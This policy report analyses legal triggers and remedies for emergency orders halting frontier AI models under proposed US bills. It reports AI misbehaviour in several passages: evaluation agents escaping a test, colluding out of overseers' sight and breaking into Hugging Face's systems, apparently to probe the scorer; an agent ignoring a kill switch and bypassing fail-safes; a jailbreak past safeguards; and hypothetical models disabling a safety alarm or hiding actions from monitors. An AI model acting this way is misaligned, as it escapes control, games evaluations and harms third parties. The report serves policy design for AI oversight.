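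Restricting one capability is harder because a model has no separate part for hacking that a developer can remove. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or put a filter in front of it, but people look for ways around both. The boundary is also hard to draw, since the June jailbreak, as Anthropic described it, was a request to fix flaws in code, and defenders want the same help. But a company running a model on its own servers can record every request, so officials could check a limit on the model's use more easily than the EPA could have checked AMVAC's proposed limits on DCPA.

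### How far the FRONTIER Act reaches

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict all or part of a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary can limit the order to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or make it depend on whether a named safeguard is in place. If a model gave dangerous help with pathogens, the Secretary could block it only for biology, only for anonymous users, or only until the developer added a filter. Under the last kind of order, the developer would know exactly how to get the restriction lifted, as airlines did when the 737-9 was grounded until inspected.

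A partial order works only if the company can tell permitted users from others, which Anthropic couldn't do when it switched off Fable 5 worldwide. The bill requires each order to include a timeline for compliance, which could give a company time to build a way to tell them apart. The bill also doesn't count access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment. If the Secretary suspended only deployment, outside testers could keep working on the model and check whether a fix had worked.

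The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "storage" of a model, but the Secretary can suspend only development, deployment and internal use. Suppose a developer finishes a model, decides it is too dangerous to use and leaves the weights on a badly protected server. Read literally, section 8 would give the Secretary nothing to suspend, even if foreign hackers were trying to break in. In 2002, by contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order reactor operators to improve their security.

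An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. Federal courts use similar wording in injunctions. A cloud company that hosted the model for the developer would probably have to stop once it had notice of the order. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A wilful violator can go to prison for up to ten years.

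### Modified and derived models

A developer could try to escape an order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. Section 8 therefore extends each order to any model made by modifying the original's weights, unless the Secretary provides otherwise. The clause covers fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware), pruning parts of a model, and merging it with another.

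Another clause covers models trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). It would cover distilled models, which may need far less computing than the original, even those below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

But it applies only to models developed after the developer receives the order. If the developer had distilled a small copy a week earlier, the order wouldn't cover the copy automatically. The Secretary might not be able to add it by name either, because an order has to identify a *frontier* model, and the copy might not be one.

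The clause could also reach too far. Developers often train new models partly on text written by older ones, so an order against one model could freeze its successor, even a safer one meant to replace it. The FAA must find that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share a fault, but Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to make a similar finding about a derived model. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order for that model, but in the meantime the bill treats the model as dangerous, much as PHMSA can treat every pipeline that uses a hazardous type of pipe.

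Neither clause expands the set of people an order binds. If a rival had secretly distilled the restricted model, its copy might be just as dangerous, but the rival would not be acting in concert with the developer. The Secretary would need to issue a separate order against the rival, after finding that its model also met the trigger.

These provisions may change. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, was reworking it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. By 26 November she had published a summary of the new version but not the text.

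### What the AI Kill Switch Act can switch off

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have the means of stopping a model in place before an incident. Under the text posted by Rep. Lieu's office, a covered company must be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to answer requests), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no access to its servers, as Anadolu points out. Officials would check compliance afterwards.

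Milder measures appear elsewhere in the bill. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Under the bill, an emergency order "may include" the four main actions, so it could probably include these milder ones too. But if the rules don't require a company to build a way to disable one capability, an official might have to choose between suspending a few accounts and shutting the whole model down.

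Neither list includes training, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would halt training across the industry without any finding about a particular model. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system at or above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a new department had staff and safety rules in place.

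The Kill Switch bill's coverage is narrow too. It applies only to models that used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The company must also offer the model to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. A company that supplies a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

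Each condition leaves a gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would reach an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test with a model OpenAI hadn't released. Read literally, the revenue condition could also exclude new products such as Fable 5, which went on sale in June 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025, though a court might treat a company's successive models as one technology. Under the price condition, a model could lose coverage as computing gets cheaper. If a model took $150 million of computing to train and cloud prices then halved, the same computing would cost $75 million and the model would no longer be covered. The Secretary could fix some of these gaps by rule, since the bill requires an annual update of both definitions.

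After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. The records are meant to help officials investigate failures, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Keeping the weights also lets the company restart the model if it wins its appeal. But someone could steal the preserved copy, and the bill sets no security standard for it.

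### Weights that are already public

Published weights have no close parallel in older safety law. Once a developer puts them online, anyone can copy them, run them on their own machines and pass them on. The developer can take down its download page and stop releasing updates, which would inconvenience casual users, but it can't switch off copies it doesn't control.

The nearest comparison to downloaded model weights is pesticide that farmers have already bought, such as the DCPA that growers still had after AMVAC stopped selling it. But pesticide gets used up and an inspector can find it in a shed, while weights never run out and the person holding them may live in another country. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, who says that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could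 shut it down". That is true of downloaded models, but a model that one company keeps on its own servers is much easier to find.

Officials could still make published weights harder to use, just as banning Galaxy Note 7 phones from aircraft limited the use of phones that owners had kept. Large models need expensive hardware, so a similar order could forbid cloud companies from running a dangerous one. Neither bill clearly allows this. The FRONTIER Act would not bind a cloud company that rented chips to someone who had downloaded the model and had no connection to its developer, because the company would not be helping the developer. A company that only posts weights for download is probably outside the Kill Switch bill, since it offers no hosted service. However, when updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available.

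An order is therefore most useful before a company publishes a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Such an assessment would give the Secretary a last chance to act while the company still held every copy.

### The same fault in every copy

When copies of an AI model have identical weights, it is easy to infer from a defect in one that the others have it too. If a tester shows that one copy can write working attack software, every exact copy can do the same. Aircraft of one design differ in age, wear and workmanship, so a crack in one may not recur in the others.

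Companies put different safeguards around the same model, so users may be able to reach an ability through one company but not another. The dispute over the June jailbreak was about safeguards. If only one company's filter had failed, an order covering every copy of the model would be too broad, unless that filter was the only thing keeping a dangerous ability out of reach. In that case, an order covering only that company would be too narrow.

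Hosted models are easier to repair than aircraft because a company can update a hosted model for every customer at once, while mechanics had to inspect the grounded 737-9s one at a time. Halts could therefore be short if someone can test the repair quickly, though downloaded copies would keep the fault.

### When other services depend on the model

An emergency order that halts an AI model to remove one danger could create another. Suppose a hospital uses a model overnight to sort 300 scans so that a doctor sees the urgent ones first. If an order halts the model at 11 pm, the scans go back to being sorted by arrival time, and a patient with bleeding in the brain might wait until morning.

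Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warned in ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thought smaller firms faced more risk because they were more likely to depend on the same few models. Both men work for companies that sell security products. The danger they describe is plausible, but neither offered figures, and its size is unknown.

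Pipeline law requires officials to consider continuity of service before they issue an industry-wide order. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, although the Secretary could exempt hospitals or give them longer to comply. The Kill Switch bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. For an emergency order, it requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. The company must notify users where practicable, but only after it receives the order.

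An exemption also creates risks. If officials were reluctant to stop any model that hospitals used, a developer could protect itself by selling to more hospitals. Thieves could also target an exempt hospital's account. Preparing a fallback in advance avoids much of this, and moving services to an earlier version, as the Kill Switch bill proposes, would often work. It would fail if the earlier version had the same fault, so the hospital in the example would do better to keep a different company's model ready, or have a doctor on call who could sort the scans by hand.

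## How do two Supreme Court rulings of 2024 affect the drafting of a trigger?

A developer that disobeyed an emergency order would probably end up in court, arguing about what the trigger means and whether it has to pay a fine. The Supreme Court changed the law on both points in June 2024, when it limited the fines that agencies can impose without a jury (27 June) and stopped requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute (28 June). The two AI bills of July 2026 handle fines quite differently from each other, and neither gives officials power to define its trigger.

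### What judges now decide for themselves

The ruling on unclear statutes came from a dispute about fishing boats. A federal agency had ordered some Atlantic herring boats to carry observers and pay them up to $710 a day, which could cut a boat's yearly returns by up to 20%. The fisheries statute allowed observers but didn't specify whether herring crews had to pay for them. The D.C. Circuit found the statute unclear and deferred to the agency under *Chevron*, a 1984 case that required judges to accept any "permissible" agency reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently.

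In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. The Administrative Procedure Act requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law", so judges must work out a statute's best reading themselves. They may give weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since, but they don't have to follow it. Judges still defer to the agency on facts and policy, and overturn its decisions on those matters only if they are arbitrary or, after a formal hearing, lack substantial evidence.

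Congress can also give an agency discretion over how to define or apply a word. The judge then sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. The Court's examples include statutes that tell an agency to define a term by regulation and statutes that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Aprill, in *Unpacking the Most Important Paragraph in Loper Bright*, reports that one law professor called the paragraph containing this rule the most important in the opinion.

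### "Imminent", "in the opinion of" and "as defined by regulations"

Suppose an engineer expects a weld on a factory tank to burst in two years. An agency orders the owner to drain the tank now, and the owner sues.

If the statute requires only an "imminent" danger, the judge decides whether two years is too long. Before 2024 the agency could have won by showing that its reading was permissible. The agency would still have an advantage on the engineer's estimate, which is a matter of fact. Some questions mix law and fact, such as whether this weld, corroding at this rate, is an imminent danger. The *Loper Bright* majority acknowledged that the Supreme Court of the 1940s did not always defer to agencies on such questions, so both sides would have cases to cite.

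Officials also have less room than before to change how they read an undefined word like "imminent." Under *Chevron*, a court might have let one administration treat a danger two years away as imminent and the next require that it be within two weeks. Now a court looks for one best meaning, which the Supreme Court regards as fixed when Congress passes the law.

The statute could instead let the agency act when a danger is imminent "in the opinion of the Administrator". The FAA's emergency power has similar wording. The Supreme Court also cited a water pollution law that depends on the "judgment" of the EPA's Administrator as an example of a law that gives an agency flexibility. Under that wording, the judge would probably ask only whether the Administrator had considered the evidence and given sensible reasons. The owner could still argue that no reasonable official would call a danger two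 years away imminent.

Congress can most clearly give an agency authority over the word's meaning by letting the agency define it by rule. The Court's example was a nuclear law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations". If an agency with this power had defined "imminent" to cover anything likely to happen within three years, the judge would apply that definition unless it went beyond the word's possible meanings or the agency had adopted it without good reasons. The drawback is that the agency has to write the rule before it needs it.

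### Who decides that an emergency exists?

A pending case about a coal plant tests a common wording that falls between a trigger that only names a condition and one that depends on an official's opinion. CMS Energy planned to retire its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan in May 2025, but shortly before the shutdown Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to keep running. He relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which applies whenever the Secretary "determines that an emergency exists", as quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*. By May 2026 the plant was running under the fourth such order, according to S&P Global.

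Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, call the department's order unprecedented in several ways. Danis (2026), who wants the court to reject the orders, writes in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that customers across the Midwest could have to pay as much as $180 million for the plant's operation up to March 2026, even if a court overturns the orders.

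Wright forced a plant to run rather than stop, but the legal question is the same. At a hearing in the D.C. Circuit on 15 May 2026, the government argued that it alone can decide whether an energy emergency exists, Inside Climate News reported. The judges asked whether an emergency depends on a need for immediate action. One raised the case of a shortage still some way off that officials want to avert, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026). The drafters of the drinking-water law allowed for such cases by factoring in the time a remedy would take.

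Section 202(c) lets the department order whatever measures "in its judgment" will best meet the emergency, as quoted in Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). Michigan can argue that this phrase gives the department discretion over the remedy, while the meaning of "emergency" remains a question of law. The government can answer that the word "determines" in the same section also grants discretion. The court had not ruled by 2 July 2026. Its ruling will matter for both AI bills, because they use similar wording. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would act "upon finding" a risk. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act once the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred.

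In February 2026 the Supreme Court strictly interpreted a different part of an emergency law, the powers it grants. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict certain foreign transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The majority distinguished a power to "regulate" imports from a power to tax them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

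That decision depended on what the President could do in an emergency, so it offers little help with drafting a trigger, but it is a reason for caution about remedies. The FRONTIER Act's power of "suspending or restricting" a model would cover a halt or a compulsory filter. An order to hand the weights to the government would be much harder to defend, even if the danger were real.

### How the AI triggers would fare

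The FRONTIER Act's trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Impending" is about as open to argument as "imminent", and the definition doesn't give the Secretary discretion to decide what the words mean. Under the House text, officials would write rules on safety plans, licences for outside assessors and which changes to a model count as substantial. They could also raise, but not lower, the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The bill doesn't give them a similar power over "imminent catastrophic risk".

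A judge would therefore have to decide whether it is the risk or the disaster that must be near. In the earlier example of a model that could help with a pathogen attack three years away, the answer would probably decide the case. The bill requires the court to overturn a final order that is "not in accordance with law". This phrase comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the judge would interpret the trigger independently.

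The Secretary's evidence would be easier to defend. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them before making a full finding and attach the results. A court would probably defer to a technical assessment that followed a published method. The method could show that an attack would take three years to prepare, but not whether a danger three years away is "impending".

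The AI Kill Switch Act posted by Rep. Lieu's office would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. A court would give the Secretary considerable room in defining these terms, because the bill expressly grants that power. Ninety days is very short for a contested rule, so the Secretary might have to use the good cause exception to skip advance comment.

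The power to update does not extend to "covered incident", the bill's trigger, or to "loss-of-control scenario", which is one kind of covered incident. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to speed up a warehouse, and the agent switches off a safety alarm that keeps stopping the machines. The company could argue that the agent pursued the goal the company intended and merely chose a bad method. The Secretary could point out that the bill lists altering safety restrictions without authorisation as an example of loss of control. A judge would have to decide what "goal" means, but would defer to the Secretary's account of what the agent did.

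The sponsors may not have wanted the Secretary to be able to redefine the trigger every year, because a Secretary with that power could also keep widening it. But this choice leaves the least settled terms in the bill to judges, who would have no earlier cases on AI to guide them.

### When a fine needs a jury

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy and his firm of securities fraud, heard the case itself, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "Suits at common law", which covers the kinds of case that courts of law heard in the past. Courts of equity sat without juries and usually ordered people to do or stop doing something.

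The remedy mattered most. A civil penalty is meant to punish and deter, so it belongs in the courts of law, as Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues (2024) explain. Fraud was also an old ground for lawsuits. The Court recognises an exception for "public rights" matters such as tax collection, immigration and foreign commerce, but it refused to apply it to Jarkesy.

*Jarkesy*'s effect on safety fines is less certain. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to impose workplace safety penalties without a jury, because cases under the safety standards did not resemble any older kind of lawsuit. *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. The Commerce Department might also be able to fine a company without a jury for violating an export letter like the one Anthropic received, since foreign commerce is on the list of public rights.

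A preventive stop order probably doesn't need a jury, because it resembles an injunction. Oddly, the owner of the factory tank could therefore lose $8.4 million from a six-week halt without any right to a jury, yet have that right before paying a $50,000 fine. If an agency kept an order in place after the danger had passed, the owner could argue that it had become a punishment, so an order that ends when the danger does is easier to defend.

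The Court clarified the rule on fines on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four mobile phone companies to pay about $196 million in total over their handling of customers' location data. AT&T won in the Fifth Circuit, while other appeals courts upheld the orders against its rivals. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC 8–1, because the orders were not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has to sue and prove the whole case to a jury. The unpaid sum earns no interest in the meantime, and the FCC can't hold the refusal against the company.

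A brief in the case counted at least eleven other federal laws with similar procedures. One of them covers hydropower operators, and a district court had paused a challenge to that law while waiting for the Supreme Court's decision. These laws look safer after it.

### The penalties in the two bills

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |
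| Other fines | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for most reporting and assessment duties; $10,000 a day for operating without a current registration |
| Who imposes the fine | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a hearing | A court, in a suit usually brought by the Attorney General |
| Fresh trial before the company must pay | The bill does not provide one | The fine comes only through a lawsuit |

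The Kill Switch bill's fines resemble the SEC's more than the FCC's because the bill does not delay payment until a trial. A company that ignored an order for 45 days could owe up to $900 million, and the department that issued the order would decide the amount. The government could defend the fines by citing *Atlas Roofing*, since refusing to shut down an AI system does not closely resemble the grounds for any long-established kind of lawsuit, but that defence is risky for such a large sum.

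Congress could remove most of the risk by copying the FCC's procedure, but companies would then feel less pressure to obey, because they could wait years for a trial before paying anything. The FRONTIER Act deals with that problem by giving the Attorney General a faster remedy. If a developer has broken an order or is about to, a judge must order it to comply, without a jury and without the proof of irreparable harm that an injunction normally requires.

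One weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that a court hearing a suit over a fine may not re-examine whether a final order was valid. The Supreme Court approved the FCC's fines partly because the agency's findings have no effect at the later trial. A developer could therefore argue that a jury must decide whether the catastrophic risk existed. For a final order, the government could reasonably answer that the jury only has to decide whether the developer disobeyed, and that the developer could have challenged the order before a judge.

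It is much weaker for a provisional order, which could lapse before any judge reviewed the evidence behind it. If the Attorney General then sued a developer for ignoring the order for all 45 days, the fine could reach $450 million.

### Could the effect be small?

Some lawyers think *Loper Bright* changed little. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) says that *Chevron* mattered only when a court disagreed with an agency's reading but still found it reasonable, and that *Chevron* was never the source of the discretion Congress expressly gives agencies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of *Chevron*, agrees that courts will review genuine grants of discretion as they did before.

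The history of emergency orders supports this view. Courts relied little on deference in the hazardous waste decisions, the disputes over dinoseb and the Utah scoops were largely about evidence, and courts never ruled on many other orders.

But the ruling left open how much weight an agency's view should still receive and how courts should police grants of discretion. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), one of whom represented the herring fishermen, raise both questions in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*. If courts police those grants closely, the phrase "in the opinion of the Administrator" will protect an agency less than the drafters expect.

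A contributor to The Regulatory Review, who had argued for the losing side in a brief, thinks *Jarkesy* could be a watershed. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the ruling could call into question more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose civil penalties. The FCC decision has since reduced that number, at least for laws that already require a lawsuit before anyone has to pay.

The argument that little has changed is less convincing for AI than for mines or pesticides. Judges have interpreted the older triggers for decades, so a mine operator can usually predict how a court will read "imminent danger". The first judge to interpret "impending catastrophic risk" would have no such decisions to follow, and a developer whose main product was offline would have good reason to dispute the phrase's meaning.

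## Which trigger wording would suit frontier AI?

A drafter can find some of these disputes before a judge does, by trying each wording on situations that officials might face:

- Tests show that an unreleased model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen. The developer has not set a release date.
- Agents under test break into an outside company's computers.
- Somebody finds a way past the safeguards of a released model that can help with serious cyberattacks.
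- A model in training hides some of its actions from its developer's monitoring but harms no one.
- Criminals steal the weights of a model that can help with serious cyberattacks.

The table shows how nine triggers would apply to these situations, assuming that each older law covered AI models and that the official could trust the evidence. The answers are this report's own judgements, based on the triggers' wording and the decisions described earlier. No court or agency has ruled on any of them. "Arguable" means that a judge could reasonably decide either way.

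| Trigger | Pathogen help | Break-in during a test | Safeguards bypassed | Hidden actions | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste law: "may present" an imminent and substantial endangerment | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Air law: "is presenting" the same endangerment | No | Arguable | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Pesticide law: serious harm likely before the ordinary procedure could end | No | Arguable | Arguable | No | Arguable |
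| Mine Act: death or serious injury expected before anyone can fix the danger | No | No | No | No | Arguable |
| Consumer product law: imminent and unreasonable risk of death or grave injury | No | No | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Rail law: an emergency situation with a hazard of death or injury | No | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Aviation design rule: one product unsafe, others of the design likely to be | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |
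| FRONTIER Act: a present or impending catastrophic risk | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| AI Kill Switch Act: a covered incident has occurred | No | Arguable | No | Yes | No |

### The close calls

In the pathogen case, the developer could rely on the Denver airport decision, because the danger depends on a release that the developer has not decided on. If the developer announced a release for next month, the triggers in the waste law and the FRONTIER Act would then probably be met. The aviation rule has no time limit, so the missing release date doesn't matter. However, an official could also use that rule to halt a model over a trivial fault.

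The break-in is a hard case because most of the older laws protect life and health. Under those laws, stolen files or passwords would matter only if physical harm could follow, for example if the agents might enter a hospital's network next. The FRONTIER Act does cover property damage, but only above $1 billion. The aviation answer assumes that the fault is in the model. If the developer had left a network connection open during one test, the case would resemble that of the aircraft hit by a forklift, and other copies of the model would be no more dangerous than before.

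The Mine Act's test depends on whether serious harm can be expected before the danger ends, so it treats a bypass and a theft of model weights differently. A company might block a bypass within a day, and an official could seldom expect a death in that time. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the danger could last for years, and a death during that time is much easier to expect. But the mine commission's decision on the Utah scoops would still require a threat within a short period, so the theft would only arguably qualify.

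It is arguable whether the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order over stolen weights, because the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce halt a model's development, release or use but not its storage. The House text classes a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. The Kill Switch bill covers a model that gains access to its own weights without permission, but not theft by a person.

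Only the Kill Switch bill clearly covers the model that hides its actions, because it lists concealment from a monitoring mechanism as an incident and ordinary training is not a test. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes evading a developer's control, but concealment alone doesn't show a material risk of mass harm. The waste cases suggest a more fitting response, in which an official could order tests of the model without halting its training. In one of them, a judge made Mallinckrodt pay for a study of the mercury before anyone knew how much harm it was doing.

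Concealed misbehaviour may also become harder to detect. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes today's misaligned models as "loud", meaning they cheat without hiding it well, and attributes this to how developers train them. Developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, so later models may keep what they miss.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face closely matched the break-in case. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that, in its words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical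 Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

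News of the break-in may have hastened the introduction of the AI Kill Switch Act, but it probably did not shape the wording. The text posted by Rep. Lieu's office is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the attack. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026), two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and Broadband Breakfast calls the break-in "the breach behind the bill".

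That may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during a test. The Secretary of Homeland Security could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's live computers were not part of one. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or limit to controlled environments. Both readings are plausible, but OpenAI's would exempt even the worst accidents a test can cause.

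The bill covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to others and earns enough from it, so its application to the unreleased model is unclear. OpenAI qualifies through its other products if the phrase refers to a company's AI models in general, but a model it had never offered to anyone falls outside the bill if the phrase refers to one particular model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved. OpenAI had given some partners access to its GPT-5.6 models in June, so at least part of the system may already have been on offer.

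If the Secretary got past both obstacles, the attack would still have to be one of the bill's four kinds of incident. Nobody reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, is the best fit. OpenAI intended its agents to hack, but only within the test, and METR's account of their motive would help the Secretary. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent ignored a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes until staff stopped it by hand, but does not make clear whether this was part of the same episode. Interfering with a shutdown instruction is also a covered incident, but the testing exclusion applies to it too.

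Congress could fix the exclusion in one line by limiting it to conduct that affects only computers the tester controls. The gap matters because Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027.

### One chance in a thousand

Suppose testers estimate that keeping a model publicly available for a year creates a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody will use it to start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. That is an average of ten deaths a year.

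Under a trigger that requires the harm to be "likely", officials could not act, because a 0.1% chance is not likely on any ordinary reading, even if the epidemic would kill ten million people. But the same trigger would allow an order against a model with a 60% chance of killing two people, or 1.2 deaths on average.

Under "may present", a judge who used the sliding scale from the lead-additive case would weigh the probability of harm together with its size, so ten expected deaths would probably justify an order. But even if the estimates were correct, about 999 of every 1,000 models halted at this level of risk would never have caused an epidemic, and developers would cite them as proof that officials were overreacting.

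A cost test would affect what an order requires more than whether officials issue one. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts at most 45 days, about an eighth of a year, so it would prevent about 1.2 expected deaths. At $12 million for each death, the figure used for the factory tank, preventing them is worth about $15 million. If the model earned $3 million a day, a full halt would cost $135 million and fail the test. An order blocking only biology questions from unverified users, at $200,000 a day, would cost $9 million and pass.

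These sums depend heavily on the estimated chance. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the 45 days would carry about 12 expected deaths, worth roughly $148 million, and even the full halt would pass. Testers have no record of past epidemics caused by AI to help them tell which estimate is right. The FRONTIER Act avoids the arithmetic by requiring a "material" risk, but it doesn't specify whether a small chance becomes material when the harm is very large.

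### The case for a loose trigger and the case for a tight one

Supporters of a loose trigger can point to how rarely officials have acted before an accident. The FAA kept the 737 MAX flying after one crash and grounded it after a second. That pattern is bad but survivable for most products, but the first AI disaster could be larger than any plane crash, and there might be no smaller accident beforehand as a warning. Evidence may also get worse as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that "it's harder to conduct oversight" of more powerful models (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). A rule requiring strong proof could therefore become harder to satisfy as the danger grew.

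Wrongly halting a model is also easier to reverse than wrongly allowing its weights to be published, because the developer can restart the model but cannot take back the weights. This argument is weaker for a hosted model that hospitals already use.

The first argument for a tight trigger is that tests are uncertain evidence of danger. A model may help novices answer questions about a pathogen without helping them get the materials or do the laboratory work. Testers can also miss an ability that a determined user would find, so the uncertainty does not always favour the developer. Two competent teams can therefore disagree, as Anthropic and the government did over the June jailbreak.

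Political misuse is the stronger reason for caution, because something like it has already happened. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled that the Defense Department's blacklisting of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation (Faegre Drinker, 2026). MeriTalk reports that a D.C. Circuit panel separately declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, so the courts have not settled the matter. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who supports a power to stop dangerous models, called the concern behind the June letter vague.

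The FRONTIER Act offers little early protection against retaliatory orders. Its exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to section 8 itself or to the Secretary's authority. A developer who claimed that a particular order was retaliation might not fit that exception and would then have to wait for a final order.

The two sides mostly worry about different parts of the trigger. Fear of a disaster without warning is a reason to accept a low likelihood of harm, while fear that the emergency power will be misused is a reason to be strict about the evidence and who assesses it. A law can do both. The banking law in *Mallen* combined an easily met threat standard with an indictment by an independent grand jury. An AI law on this model would still need someone to fill the grand jury's role.

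### Using a developer's own danger thresholds

One option is to tie the trigger to developers' own thresholds. Large developers publish levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce their tests and thresholds in advance, then test at set intervals to get a "real-time indicator of catastrophic risk". This trigger would avoid arguments about what counts as "imminent", and a company would find it hard to dismiss its own results.

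OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how this might work. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical", the level of hacking ability above "High" in its safety framework, according to Reuters. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it the first of its models to reach that level, and two days later the company began giving selected customers access. Only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

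If a Critical rating had automatically triggered a halt, the order would have stopped the restricted version too. The rating describes what the model can do without safeguards, and an official also needs to know whether the safeguards work.

An automatic halt would also discourage honest ratings. In February OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking ability as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. A company that expected a government order at the next level would have good reason to stop taking such precautions. Careful developers with low thresholds would also face halts before careless ones with high thresholds.

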